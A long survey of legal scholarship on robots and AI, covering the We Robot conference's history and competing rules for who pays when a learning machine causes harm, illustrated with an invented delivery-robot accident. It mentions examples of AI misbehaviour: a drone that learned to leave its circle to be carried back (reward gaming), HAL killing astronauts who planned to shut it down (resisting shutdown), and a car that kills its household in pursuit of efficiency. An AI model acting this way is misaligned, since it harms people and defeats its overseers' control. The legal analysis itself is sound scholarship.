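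At We Robot, an expert discussant summarizes and analyzes each paper in place of a presentation by its authors, according to the University of Ottawa's *We Robot 2020 Conference* (2020). The authors reply very briefly, and the rest of the session goes to the audience. The organizers put the papers online a month ahead and ask everyone to read them. Most sessions at We Robot (2012) already followed this format. The discussant often came from another discipline. In 2016, for example, Kerr introduced a paper on robots and the law by Bill Smart, a roboticist at Oregon State University. That year Smart also taught a workshop called "The Robot Revolution has been Rescheduled (until we can debug the sensors)". Grossman remembers him arranging conference guests in formation to show how hard it is to get a robot to do anything.

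The conference returned to Miami in 2014, 2016 and 2019. Stanford hosted it in 2013 and 2018, the University of Washington in 2015 and Yale in 2017. Ottawa planned to host it in April 2020, but the pandemic delayed the meeting until September and moved it online. In 2016 Calo, Froomkin and Kerr published *Robot Law*, a book that drew mainly on papers from earlier meetings, according to We Robot.

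### What makes a robot different

In the 1990s, lawyers argued over whether the internet deserved its own legal field. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, said that such a field made no more sense than a "law of the horse", since students learn more about horse sales and horse kicks from courses on contracts and torts. Lawrence Lessig, then at Harvard, replied that lawyers could learn something general from studying the internet, because the design of software controls what people can do, much as law does.

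Robot law faced the same objection, and Calo answered it in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (*California Law Review*, 2015). He called a technology exceptional if its spread would require systematic changes to law or legal institutions. He thought robots would meet this test because they combine three qualities that the internet did not: embodiment, emergence and social valence. He defined a robot as a machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the world.

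Embodiment means that a robot can cause physical harm. American courts had rarely held software companies liable when a program crashed and destroyed someone's work, and in 1996 Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Calo doubted that this tolerance would last once software could injure people.

Emergence means that a robot can behave in useful or harmful ways that nobody specifically programmed. Calo imagined a hybrid car whose makers let it experiment with ways to save fuel. The car learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its engine all night in the garage, and the fumes kill the household. The makers never intended this and may not have been able to foresee it, so the family's relatives might struggle to prove their case. Karnow had raised the same difficulty with his air traffic system in 1996, and he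 brought a paper on tort law and machine learning to the 2013 meeting.

The car is also a small example of the indifference that worried Scherer. Calo used the story only to ask who would be liable. That question is enough when the manufacturer can correct the software in the other cars after the first deaths, but not after a general loss of control.

Social valence is people's tendency to respond to robots as if they were alive. Soldiers, for example, have held funerals for bomb-disposal robots. Calo expected this tendency to cause problems for a legal system that sorts the world into persons and things, because people would not consistently treat robots as either.

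Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, replied to Calo in the same law review's online companion with *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). He argued that a technology's legal importance depends on how people use it and how it changes their relations with one another, both of which can shift as it spreads, and he denied that it has essential qualities to which the law must respond. He saw little point in a sharp line between robots and AI programs without bodies. Balkin agreed with Calo about emergence, however. Playing on Lessig's phrase "code is law", he called the code of robots and AI systems lawless, since it would produce behavior that people had not planned or expected. He saw the resulting legal problem as how to divide rights and responsibilities among the humans involved.

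Balkin's other main concern was what he called the substitution effect, in which people use a robot in place of a human or an animal for some purposes and treat it as an object for others. A person might confide in a robot companion in the evening and sell it the next morning. He expected the law to have trouble with such cases for a long time, because people would change how they treated the robot whenever it suited them.

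Later technology supports Balkin on this point. Large language models surprise their makers and people grow attached to chatbots, although these systems have no bodies. Calo had described two of the qualities that would matter most in general AI, but he had tied them to a third, embodiment, which general AI does not need.

Smart and Neil Richards, a privacy scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, warned against treating robots as people in *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, the paper that opened the 2012 conference. They defined a robot as a constructed system that shows both physical and mental agency but is not alive in the biological sense, and used the term "Android Fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that such a system is like a human. They pointed out that judges reason by analogy and that a bad analogy can mislead courts for decades. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that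 tapping a telephone line was not a search, because the police had not entered anyone's home, and it did not abandon that view until 1967. A judge who pictures a robot as a person may likewise ask what the robot intended and overlook the people who designed it. Smart thought of robots as tools, and Grossman took the title of her account of the meeting from his phrase "a really fancy hammer with a gun".

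This was good advice for a court deciding who should pay for an injury, and it still is. But thinking of a robot as a tool can mislead, because ordinary tools don't look for ways around their users. Calo's car does something like that without being anything like a person, so one can worry about loss of control without committing the Android Fallacy.

### What the papers were about

The table below counts the 87 papers in the main sessions of six meetings, each once, under the subject that best fits its title. Liability includes responsibility and punishment for what machines do, personhood includes rights for machines, policing includes interrogation, and work includes taxes on automation. Posters, demonstrations, workshops and talks without a paper do not count. The titles come from the programs of We Robot (2012), We Robot (2014) and We Robot (2016), Stanford Law School's *We Robot 2018*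 (2018), the revised program that Froomkin posted in February 2019 (*We Robot Preliminary Program, Update 1*), and the University of Ottawa's *Papers discussed as part of the virtual edition of We Robot 2020* (2020).

| Subject | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury and liability | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Personhood | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
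| Privacy and surveillance | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Weapons and policing | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Work | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other subjects | 3 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 46 |
| All papers | 12 | 15 | 11 | 16 | 16 | 17 | 87 |

Weapons and policing took up half of the first program, including a panel of four papers on military robots, and then nearly disappeared. Injury and liability came up every year, beginning with F. Patrick Hubbard's 2012 paper on "sophisticated robots". The papers on work were concentrated in 2018, when speakers discussed truck drivers, factory robots and whether robots should pay taxes. Personhood came up less often than its fame would suggest, though two posters in 2016 also dealt with it. More than half of the papers were on other subjects, ranging from patents and copyright to robots in schools,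 on sidewalks and in solitary confinement cells.

Some of these choices are debatable, but few could affect the row for loss of control. Even if the three closest papers all counted, they would be only three of the 87. Josh Storrs Hall, who had written a book about giving machines a conscience, offered a "roadmap" to machine agency in 2012. Jason Millar and Kerr wrote that year about delegating decisions to expert robots and relinquishing control to them. In 2020 Liam McCoy and colleagues discussed "meaningful human control" where people and machines make high-stakes decisions together. The last two papers are about whether a human should stay in charge of a particular kind of decision, a narrower question than whether humans could stop a very capable system working against them.

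Titles do not show what people said at the conferences, and the table leaves out three years. Robohub's *We Robot* (2013) lists that year's sessions, which dealt with torts, patents, privacy and weapons. Tech Policy Lab's *Watch We Robot 2015* (2015) describes talks on medical robots, trade law, brain implants and the human habit of seeing life in machines. No title in either list concerns loss of control. Grossman's report on the 2017 conference at Yale, Pelican Crossing's *Have robot, will legislate* (2017), mentions the 23 principles from the Asilomar conference, some of which dealt with superintelligence. But she later summarized that year's discussion of risk as concentrating on the intermediate period, when automation and human norms have to coexist.

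Other law schools did cover the subject. About six weeks after the Yale meeting, Arizona State University's law school held its fifth annual conference on emerging technologies. The first plenary session was on existential and catastrophic risks (*Governance of Emerging Technologies*, 2017).

### Why general software got little room

The We Robot conference shifted from robots toward software over the decade. In 2012, nine of the twelve titles mentioned robots in some form. In 2020, only two of seventeen did. Grossman writes that by 2019 the danger on the immediate horizon seemed to be less robots than the "pile of math that does some stuff" that people call AI. The software in the 2020 papers did not need a robot body, but each program still had a particular job, such as recognizing faces, guessing emotions from text or making decisions for government agencies.

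Calo had considered robots without a fixed function before the first conference. In *Open Robotics* (2011), published in the *Maryland Law Review*, he argued that robots would succeed as personal computers had, if outsiders could write software for them, add parts and find uses that the makers had never imagined. He saw liability as the danger. The maker of an open robot, unlike the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner, cannot list what might go wrong, because it does not know how customers will use the robot. Fear of lawsuits might therefore push companies toward closed, single-function robots. Calo proposed giving makers of open robots limited immunity for what users did with them, and compared it to the protection that American law gives websites and gun manufacturers.

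A general-purpose model raises much the same legal problem as an open robot, because its maker does not choose the uses and cannot foresee them all. Calo thought this generality was valuable and that lawsuits might destroy it, so he proposed reducing the maker's liability. An author worried about advanced AI risk would be inclined to increase that liability, because the maker may be the only party able to test the system before anyone else uses it. At the 2013 meeting, Diana Cooper instead suggested governing open robots through licenses. But participants in these discussions assumed that somebody was using the robot, and did not consider what happens when the machine acts against the wishes of both its maker and its user.

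Woodrow Hartzog, then a law professor in Alabama, addressed risks of a similar scale in a talk on consumer protection in Seattle in 2015. Scherer was about to post his proposal for a new federal agency that would certify AI systems, but Hartzog thought the existing Federal Trade Commission could protect people who buy robots. He recommended a "light but steady response", which is probably enough for a robot that misleads its owner or leaks recordings from the living room.

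The best reason for the organizers' choice of near-term robots is that it let lawyers and engineers work on machines they could examine. Stanford Law School's *We Robot* (2013) announced a focus on the "immediate commercial prospects of robotics". These robots were about to enter streets and hospitals, where they would hurt particular people, and their designs could still be changed. Engineers could also correct lawyers who imagined machines far cleverer than any that existed. If the participants had discussed superintelligence, they would have had no machine to examine and no one present who had built one.

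In 2016 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish presented a paper at We Robot on the "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, she argued, the human nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. The abstract, in We Robot's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, describes the problem as a mismatch between control and responsibility. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona a few weeks before We Robot met at Stanford, and the participants returned to Elish's idea. Prosecutors eventually declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver.

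However, this reason justifies spending most, but not all, of the conference on existing machines. A single session on loss of control would have displaced one paper. The engineers' skepticism was also better evidence about robots than about software. Smart was right that sensors are unreliable and that robots struggle with simple physical tasks, but a program that writes text or plays Go depends on neither sensors nor physical skill. Robots and software progressed at very different speeds after 2012, and a field that learned about AI largely from roboticists was likely to be late to notice the difference.

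The organizers did think about the future. In a 2019 paper, Stephanie Ballard and Calo argued for using forecasting methods in robot law. The paper starts from the difficulty of predicting how a technology will evolve, according to the summary by We Robot (2019). Calo and Kristen Thomasen, a law professor at the University of Windsor in Ontario, were to discuss a paper on dystopias as a source of robot law in Ottawa in April 2020, but it is not among the papers that participants discussed online that September. By then OpenAI had released GPT-3, but most of the work on the September papers was finished before anyone outside the company could try it.

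### The meetings of 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT did not change the conference immediately. Grossman's summary of the 2023 meeting in Boston, ten months after ChatGPT's release, is about a drone delivery service that participants struggled to make more useful than bicycle couriers. The main conference skipped 2024 to return to its usual April date, although We Robot's *The WeRobot will come to Berlin* describes a first European edition that October.

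The University of Windsor hosted the 2025 meeting a few months into the second Trump administration. According to netwars, the sudden change in relations between the United States and its neighbors drew attention to imbalances of power in AI systems. In the workshops, a librarian proposed a useful kind of AI quite unlike what companies were selling, and participants tried applying existing laws to new situations.

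The conference met in Berlin in April 2026, and its program (We Robot 2026) includes a panel on "AI safety and assurance". In one of the panel's papers, Veronica Paternolli (University of Verona) and Calo argue for applying negligence law to "agentic AI". Another paper surveys audits of AI systems that are part of larger systems. On a separate panel about who is responsible when systems fail, Gleb Papyshev and colleagues proposed "AI risk bonds" as a market mechanism for governing liability, similar in purpose to Karnow's Turing Registry. Shira Gur-Arieh of Harvard Law School discussed how large language models affect uncertainty in the law.

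Software without a body and its failures are therefore established topics at We Robot. Of the fifteen titles in Berlin, five still mention robots and none mentions extinction or humans losing control of AI. We Robot's *WR 26 workshop program* (2026) lists an introduction to robot ethics and a visit to a robot laboratory as the final items of the workshop held the day before the conference.

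## Who should pay when an autonomous machine causes harm, 2012 to 2020

Scholars who wrote about injury and liability, at We Robot and in the law reviews, shared the concern that a machine that keeps learning after its sale can injure someone when nobody was careless and every part works. Claims of negligence and of a defective product may then both fail. The philosopher Asaro called this the liability problem in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Calo summed up the example of his hybrid car in Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars, Thinking Machines Will Test Limits Of Tort Law*: "Something goes wrong, but there's no perpetrator."

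The proposals are easier to compare on a single accident, so this example returns to the delivery robot, with invented numbers. The maker has sold 10,000 robots. Its engineers programmed them to slow down near doorways but also let them adjust their driving to save time. After some months on a busy street, one robot has learned that people who step out of a doorway nearly always stop if it keeps going, so it no longer slows down. A woman steps out of a bakery, does not see the robot, and breaks her hip. Her medical bills, lost wages and pain come to $200,000. Over their working lives, all the robots together will cause 40 injuries about this costly, ten of them at doorways, compared with 100 if human couriers had made the same deliveries.

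*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) describes engineers training a drone to fly to the center of a circle. The drone began to leave the circle whenever it came near the edge. The engineers eventually realized that they had switched it off and carried it back inside each time it strayed, so it had learned that leaving was a quick way to the middle.

The woman would struggle to prove negligence, because the engineers tested the robot and the shop followed the manual. A judge might find the collision foreseeable, as with Karnow's air traffic system, but the woman would still have to name a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. She would have a better chance with a product liability claim.

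### What she must prove under existing law

F. Patrick Hubbard, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, brought a paper on this subject to the first We Robot meeting in 2012. In notes on the session, *Regulation of Liability For Risks of Physical Injury From “Sophisticated Robots”*, Blackman (2012) listed the alternatives that came up, such as easing the victim's burden of proof, treating the robot as an employee, and licensing. In the published version of the paper, *Sophisticated Robots*, Hubbard (2014) used driverless cars as his main example and concluded that the existing system "provides an appropriate balance of innovation and liability for personal injury".

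Under that system the woman would claim that the robot's design was defective. Courts in some American states ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Courts in other states use the risk-utility test. They ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, comparing the cost of the change with the harm it would prevent.

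David Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor who had directed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, applied both tests to a real accident. In 1957 a Louisiana appeals court excused a driver who had hit a Mrs. Arnold as she hurried across a New Orleans street, because a human being "is not a mechanical robot". In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) replaced the driver with a driverless car. Suppose driverless cars can generally avoid a person they detect 12 feet away. If a car detects Mrs. Arnold at 15 feet and still hits her, it has performed worse than is normal for its industry, and she should win. If the cars need 15 feet and she appears at 12, she has to show that a better design was available at a reasonable cost. She would probably have to hire an engineer and an economist to show this.

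The delivery robot is a harder case. The obvious alternative design is a fixed speed limit near doorways that learning cannot override, which would prevent the ten doorway injuries and their $2 million in harm. If slower deliveries cost $300 over the life of each robot, the limit costs $3 million in total, the existing design is not defective, and the woman gets nothing. If they cost $150, the limit costs $1.5 million, the existing design is defective, and she gets her $200,000. Her claim depends on a figure that the maker knows and she does not. If her experts charge $100,000 and she has an even chance of winning, her expected gain from suing is zero even before her lawyer takes a share.

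Hubbard's side can answer part of this well, because courts already help victims who cannot find the defect. From about 2009, Toyota received some 60,000 complaints that its cars accelerated on their own, but engineers never isolated a cause. An Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million after one crash, relying on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets jurors infer a fault when an accident is of a kind that seldom happens without one. Toyota then moved to settle about 400 other injury cases. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, proposed building on the doctrine to settle questions of fault. He called the plans of "leading experts" to upend conventional liability ahistorical and unnecessary.

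This works best when similar failures keep happening, because a single strange accident doesn't support such an inference. Even if the robot's records in the bakery case showed exactly what it had learned, the woman would still be unable to identify a defect.

### Strict liability for accidents without human error

Vladeck thought ordinary product liability was adequate wherever somebody could trace an accident to human error. He wanted a new rule for other accidents and introduced it with HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL runs a spacecraft and kills most of the crew when the astronauts plan to shut it down. Vladeck imagined the survivor returning to Earth and seeking compensation for the deaths. If bad programming was to blame, HAL's makers would pay under existing law. But product liability would not help if HAL had taught itself to defy an instruction never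 to harm people. Neither would the law of agency, which makes employers answer for what employees do at work but excuses them when an employee goes off on a "frolic" of their own.

HAL is a clear case of loss of control, and Vladeck cited Bostrom and Joy on machines that might break their rules. But he used HAL's story to ask who owes damages. He then discussed driverless cars, whose unexplained accidents he expected to be rare. In his main example, a car's designers have instructed it to do almost anything to avoid hitting a person, even steer into a wall. Instead, the car brakes gently, which protects its passenger but injures Mrs. Arnold.

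He proposed strict liability "completely uncoupled from notions of fault" for such cases. He thought it unfair to make a blameless victim bear the loss when the companies could spread it through their prices. Lawsuits over complex products were becoming ruinously expensive, and he expected companies to innovate more readily under a predictable rule. He could not rely on one traditional ground for strict liability, that an activity is exceptionally dangerous, because driverless cars would probably be much safer than the cars they replaced.

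He also asked which company should pay. Car buyers usually sue the manufacturer, but the failure might lie in a sensor or code from another company, and the manufacturer could not recover its money from that supplier without proof of a defect. Vladeck adapted a doctrine called common enterprise, which the Federal Trade Commission uses to hold related companies liable for one another's frauds. Every company that helped create the vehicle would be liable for the whole sum. The woman outside the bakery could collect her $200,000 from either the robot's maker or the software company without showing which was at fault. The shop would not normally owe her anything, since Vladeck saw no reason to burden an owner who did nothing to cause the accident.

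Strict liability would not necessarily make the doorway safer. If the companies had to pay for all 40 injuries, they would owe $8 million, or $800 a robot. They would still leave out a fixed speed limit that cost $3 million, because it would save them only $2 million. They would adopt the limit at $1.5 million, just as they would under the risk-utility test. A general result in the economics of accident law is that a company takes the same precautions under either rule if courts judge precautions accurately. The rules differ in who bears the remaining losses and in the price of the robot. In practice, strict liability probably encourages more care, because victims are more likely to sue when they don't need experts.

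The weak point in Vladeck's proposal is the boundary between his two kinds of accident. The woman's lawyer could say that letting a robot learn on a public sidewalk was itself a defective design. The companies would answer that the design was reasonable and the accident could be explained, because they would pay nothing only if both were true. The battle of experts that Vladeck wanted to avoid could return as a battle over which kind of accident it was.

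### Comparing the machine with a person

In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott, a physician and law professor at the University of Surrey, argued that the law was already too hard on machines. It judged people by negligence but held the makers of defective machines strictly liable, which he said discouraged businesses from replacing people with safer machines.

Abbott gave the example of a human driver and a computer driver that each cover ten billion miles. The human causes one death every 100 million miles and the computer one every billion, so together they cause 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer would reduce the total only to 101, while replacing the human with a second copy of the original computer would reduce it to 20. Abbott concluded that once machines are safer than people, the law should accept a weaker incentive to improve them in return for faster adoption.

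His rule would apply when a machine does a job that a person could do. If the supplier proved that the machine was safer on average than a person, the court would judge the accident by negligence, asking whether the machine's act was careless rather than whether its design was defective. A crane's maker would still be strictly liable if the crane tipped over because of a flaw, but if a computer operating the crane dropped a steel frame in the wrong place, the court would treat the mistake as it would a human operator's. The supplier would pay in either case. Strict liability would return if, for example, a carmaker had predicted one death every 200 million miles and the plaintiff showed one every 50 million, which is worse than human drivers. Scherer's certification scheme also moved companies from strict liability to negligence, but an agency would have decided which systems qualified.

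The robot's maker can show 40 injuries against the couriers' 100, so the court asks what a careful courier with a cart would have done at the bakery door. A careful courier would probably have slowed down, so the woman recovers her $200,000. She receives more under this rule, which was meant to reduce liability, than she did under the risk-utility test when the speed limit cost $300, because the court no longer asks what a safer design would have cost. Abbott assumed that suppliers are strictly liable today. That is doubtful for design defects because, as Lemley and Casey point out, the risk-utility test is a test of reasonableness much like negligence.

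Abbott's claim that strict liability discourages automation is also weaker than it looks, because companies with much safer machines can owe less even under the harsher rule. If 60 of the couriers' 100 accidents are due to carelessness, their employers owe $12 million. The robot companies would owe $8 million even if they paid for every accident their robots caused. Abbott himself reported that 94 percent of car crashes involve human error. The robot companies could still owe more if victims find human carelessness hard to prove, or if juries award more against a large company than against a driver. The difference is also smaller when the machine is only slightly better than a person. Guerra and Pi (2024), in *Tort Law for Robots*, later built an economic model in which the efficient rule depends on how far the technology has developed.

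Abbott's more radical idea was that once machines were safer than people and practical to buy, courts should judge people by what a computer would have done. He gave the example of a driver going 40 miles an hour who hits a child 150 feet ahead, when an automated car would have stopped in about 100 feet. The driver would be liable even after doing everything a person could. Under his proposal, courts would eventually compare machines with other machines, too.

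### Testing records and compensation funds

Two of the most detailed proposals dealt only with vehicles. In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld of New York University argued that cars running the same software are in effect one driver with enormous experience, so a court could judge the whole fleet's record. Under his proposal, a manufacturer would meet its duty to design a reasonably safe system if testing before sale showed that the system was at least twice as safe as conventional cars and the manufacturer warned buyers about the remaining risk. It would still be strictly liable for malfunctions, such as those caused by programming bugs.

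The delivery robots, with 40 injuries against 100, would pass such a test. The woman would recover damages only if a court called what the robot had learned about doorways a malfunction. But the test suits a fleet whose software stays the same, or changes only when the manufacturer updates every vehicle. If each robot learns separately on its own street, the test results may no longer describe it, and it was this learning after sale that created the puzzle.

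Kenneth Abraham of the University of Virginia and Robert Rabin of Stanford proposed the largest departure from ordinary lawsuits in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). Once highly automated vehicles were common, manufacturers would finance a fund that compensated people for bodily injuries arising from the vehicles' operation, with no need to prove a defect. Karnow's proposed Turing Registry would also have paid regardless of fault, and Vladeck had pointed to a federal program that compensates children injured by vaccines and is funded by a tax on the vaccines.

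Unlike the other proposals, a fund of this kind would pay the woman even if she tripped and fell directly in front of the robot and neither a courier nor any other robot could have stopped in time. Rules based on defects, carelessness or unexplained behavior would not help her in that case.

### The people who use the machine

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), Andrew Selbst of the University of California, Los Angeles, turned to people who use AI for advice or assistance, such as doctors who use diagnostic software. Selbst argued that users often cannot anticipate the errors of a system whose reasoning they cannot follow, and that people are poor at supervising machines. A harmed patient's negligence claim may therefore fail because the doctor acted reasonably.

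A shop might pay an employee to watch twenty robots on a screen and stop any that misbehave. If the employee has two seconds to notice a woman in danger and misses her, a court that asks what a reasonable person could have done will probably excuse the employee. The woman then bears the loss unless she can win against the maker. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the opposite mistake, blaming the nearest human. Either can happen, depending on how much attention a court expects of someone watching a screen. Discussing the Uber crash in Arizona, Lemley and Casey asked whether the backup driver was responsible for failing to take over, or whether it was unreasonable of Uber to give a person that job at all.

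Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, offered a way to make the business behind the user pay. She treated an AI system as an agent and asked who its principal is, meaning the person or company it acts for. If the shop is the principal, it is liable for a careless robot as it would be for a careless courier. Vladeck's objection about frolics may defeat this approach for HAL, but not for the delivery robot, which was hurrying to make the shop's deliveries. The principal is harder to identify when a shop rents the robot, the maker updates it remotely, and a third company monitors it.

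The table shows what the woman would receive under each rule. The first column gives the amounts if a fixed speed limit costs $300 a robot.

| Rule | She steps out of the bakery | She trips into the robot's path |
|---|---|---|
| Existing product liability | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Shared strict liability where no human error explains the accident | $200,000 from any of the companies | Probably nothing |
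| Negligence for machines safer than people | $200,000 from the supplier | Nothing |
| The fleet's testing record | Nothing, unless the lesson counts as a malfunction | Nothing |
| Employer's liability, with the shop as principal | $200,000 from the shop | Nothing |
| A fund financed by manufacturers | Compensation from the fund | Compensation from the fund |

The results differ mainly because courts would compare the robot with different things. Under the risk-utility test, they would compare it with a better robot, so the price of the better robot matters. Under negligence, they would compare it with a person, which favors the woman whenever the machine does something a careful person would not. If they used the fleet's record, they would compare it with the average of many people's driving, and one strange accident hardly changes a fleet's record. Vladeck's strict liability and the fund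 require no comparison, although a court applying Vladeck's rule must first decide what kind of accident it was.

### Prices and orders

Lemley and Casey, who had presented their paper at We Robot in 2018, examined the law of remedies, meaning what a court can do for someone who has won a lawsuit. Winning does not by itself change how the robot behaves afterward. Courts mostly order defendants to pay money, or to do or stop doing something. Both remedies are designed for defendants who want to avoid punishment, but a robot responds to a penalty only if someone has written one into its code.

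Programmers can do this by writing an absolute rule, such as never crossing a red light, or by assigning the act a penalty and letting the robot weigh it against the benefits. Lemley and Casey thought most robots would need the second approach, because ordinary rules have unstated exceptions. Human drivers know, for example, that they may run a red light to escape an oncoming truck. But a robot that weighs every law this way resembles the "bad man" of the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who suggested that to understand the law one should look at it as someone who cares only about the penalties would.

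Suppose the fleet of delivery robots passes two billion doorways in its working life and injures ten people. At $200,000 an injury, the expected cost of not slowing down is 0.1 cents per doorway. Slowing down costs 0.15 cents in lost time, so a robot with accurate prices keeps going. This is the same risk-utility calculation that defeated the woman's claim. Jurors who saw it might be appalled and award $1 million next time, which would raise the expected cost to 0.5 cents and make the robot slow down. Lemley and Casey foresaw this sort of feedback, in which pricing an injury changes how a jury views it. They also noted that many robots maximize something other than profit, so engineers would have to convert injuries into whatever the robot maximizes.

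Court orders to change a machine's behavior are harder still, because the owner usually cannot rewrite the software and the developer may not know how to make the machine forget what it has learned. If a judge ordered a driverless car never to hit a pedestrian, the order would in effect set an infinite penalty for a collision, and the car might avoid city streets altogether. A court could also order the company to train a new system from scratch, or to withdraw the machine from service, which Lemley and Casey called a "robot death penalty".

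They had reached, through the law of remedies, the problem that Scherer took from Bostrom, that it is very hard to tell a machine exactly what people want. But they treated it as a problem for judges drafting orders, and assumed that someone could still take the machine out of service. They allowed in a footnote that one absolute prohibition seemed worth including, "Don't become Skynet", a reference to the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

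### Why the driverless car became the standard case

Lemley and Casey defined robots broadly enough to include software without a body, but most of the others used cars as their main example. They did so partly because of timing. By early 2014 Google had tested driverless cars over hundreds of thousands of miles of public road, and law professors and students were publishing many articles about them. Vladeck thought autonomous military drones might arrive first, but he set them aside because the law of war would displace product liability. Another reason was the harm done by road crashes, which Abbott put at more than 37,000 deaths a year and about $242 billion in the United States. He said his analysis would apply to any computer doing a person's job, such as IBM's Watson, which was then advising cancer doctors, but nearly all of his calculations were about cars.

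A car has an identifiable manufacturer with money and control over the price, so it is natural to make the manufacturer pay for harm and let it pass the cost on to buyers. Lemley and Casey observed that this is less natural when strangers have written some of the code as free software, or when users have changed the machine's behavior. Their example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users taught it to post racist remarks, and Microsoft withdrew it after sixteen hours. Lemley and Casey did not think that Tay was defective or that Microsoft had misused it.

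A crash is easy to investigate. It involves one vehicle, or a few, at a known place and time, and the car records what it was doing. Lemley and Casey pointed out that a navigation program, by contrast, could harm many people slightly by sending highway traffic through quiet streets. Those people might never learn the cause, and few would have a loss worth suing over.

Governments have counted road deaths and miles driven for decades, so human drivers provide a standard for comparison. Abbott's rule and Geistfeld's both need such a record. The rules offer little guidance for a system that does something no person has done, or for a general-purpose model with too many uses for a single safety record to cover.

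The size of the harm shaped the conclusions most. Car crashes cause modest, independent losses that insurers can price, which is why Vladeck could dismiss the argument from exceptional danger and manufacturers could finance a fund like Abraham and Rabin's. Abbott imagined a self-driving car that was better than people at avoiding other vehicles generally but worse at avoiding white ones. He would still have applied the lenient negligence rule because there would be fewer collisions overall, though he added in parentheses that this assumed the collisions with white cars did no disproportionate harm. That assumption is reasonable for cars, but it would fail for a system that is usually safer than people and has a small chance of causing a loss too large for anyone to pay. Abbott's opening list of harms that machines might do included inadvertently starting a war, but he had no separate rule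 for that.

### Where the debate stood in 2020

Choi (2018), in *Crashworthy Code*, surveyed the arguments about who should pay when software kills or injures people and found that "no consensus has emerged". Some writers thought that victims should never bear the cost of a fully automated decision, others feared that lawsuits would crush the companies, and others thought that existing law needed only time to adapt. Casey's complaint about leading experts a year later suggests that calls for reform were prominent enough to need an answer, but it does not show that most scholars accepted them. Selbst's 2020 article added a new group of defendants to the debate but did not settle the older dispute.

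Nearly everyone treated the subject as one of accidents, and asked which rule would compensate victims and reduce injuries without discouraging useful machines. Hubbard, Vladeck and Abbott all addressed this question, though Hubbard and Vladeck disagreed about whether the law should change. Most writers expected the companies that made and sold the machine to pay, whatever the victim had to prove, but Lior and Selbst gave more attention to the people who used it. In 2019, Lemley and Casey referred readers to the growing literature on how courts should apply existing law to robots. Three of the four articles they listed were about automated vehicles, and the fourth, by Froomkin and a co-author, was about self-defense against robots and drones. This is a small sample, but it matches the examples that Hubbard, Vladeck and Abbott had chosen.

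Courts had hardly tested any of these theories. In January 2018 Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, sued General Motors after a collision with one of its self-driving cars in San Francisco. He claimed that the car itself had driven negligently, an argument close to the test Abbott had proposed that month. The parties settled, so no judge ruled on whether a car can be negligent.

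## Legal personhood for machines, 2010 to 2019

If Nilsson's case had reached judgment, General Motors would have had to pay any damages, because a car can't own property or be sued. Most writers on liability accepted this. Over the same decade, other lawyers looked at whether a machine could have a legal status of its own. A court might treat it as someone's agent or as a criminal defendant, a founder might put it in charge of a company, or a legislature might create a new kind of legal person for it, as the European Parliament considered doing in 2016 and 2017. Solum had raised the idea in 1992 with his AI trustee, but by 2010 programs were already trading shares and buying advertising without anyone approving each deal.

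### Software as an agent

Samir Chopra, a philosopher at Brooklyn College, and Laurence White, a lawyer, began with contracts in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). Suppose the shop with the delivery robot also has a program that orders packaging and is limited to $5,000 an order. One night it orders $50,000 worth. If the program is only a tool, like a telephone, the shop has placed the order and must pay.

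Chopra and White preferred the law of agency, which Lior later applied to accidents. A principal must honor a contract if it gave the agent authority to make it, or if it led the other side to think so. When a shop's program orders more than it is authorized to, the supplier could hold the shop to the order if the shop had paid for similar ones before, but not if the supplier knew about the limit. This is a sensible way to divide the risk. The law also usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work. If programs were treated the same way, a company whose programs scan customers' email could not escape responsibility by pointing out that no human had read it.

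The American Law Institute had rejected the idea a few years earlier. Its *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of the subject, described programs as instruments of the people who use them and said they could not be agents. Chopra and White answered that agents had not always been persons, since Roman slaves made binding contracts for their owners while the law treated the slaves as property. They also argued that nothing in the concept of a legal person excluded a program, and that lawmakers should decide whether to grant the status by asking whether it would be useful.

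Agency law has a gap here, however. A human agent who exceeds her authority may owe the supplier damages, but a program has nothing to pay with. Agency law also assumes that the principal can revoke the agent's authority. If the shop tells its suppliers to ignore the program, later orders will not bind the shop, but the program may go on sending them, and agency law does not help anyone stop it.

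### Machines as criminals

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law, opened *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) with the death of a Japanese factory worker in 1981. In his account, a robot identified the worker as a threat to its mission and pushed him into a nearby machine. Industrial robots of that period repeated fixed movements and could not identify threats, so the story is a poor example of AI. Hallevy asked whom a prosecutor could charge if a machine did act this way, and he proposed three models of criminal liability.

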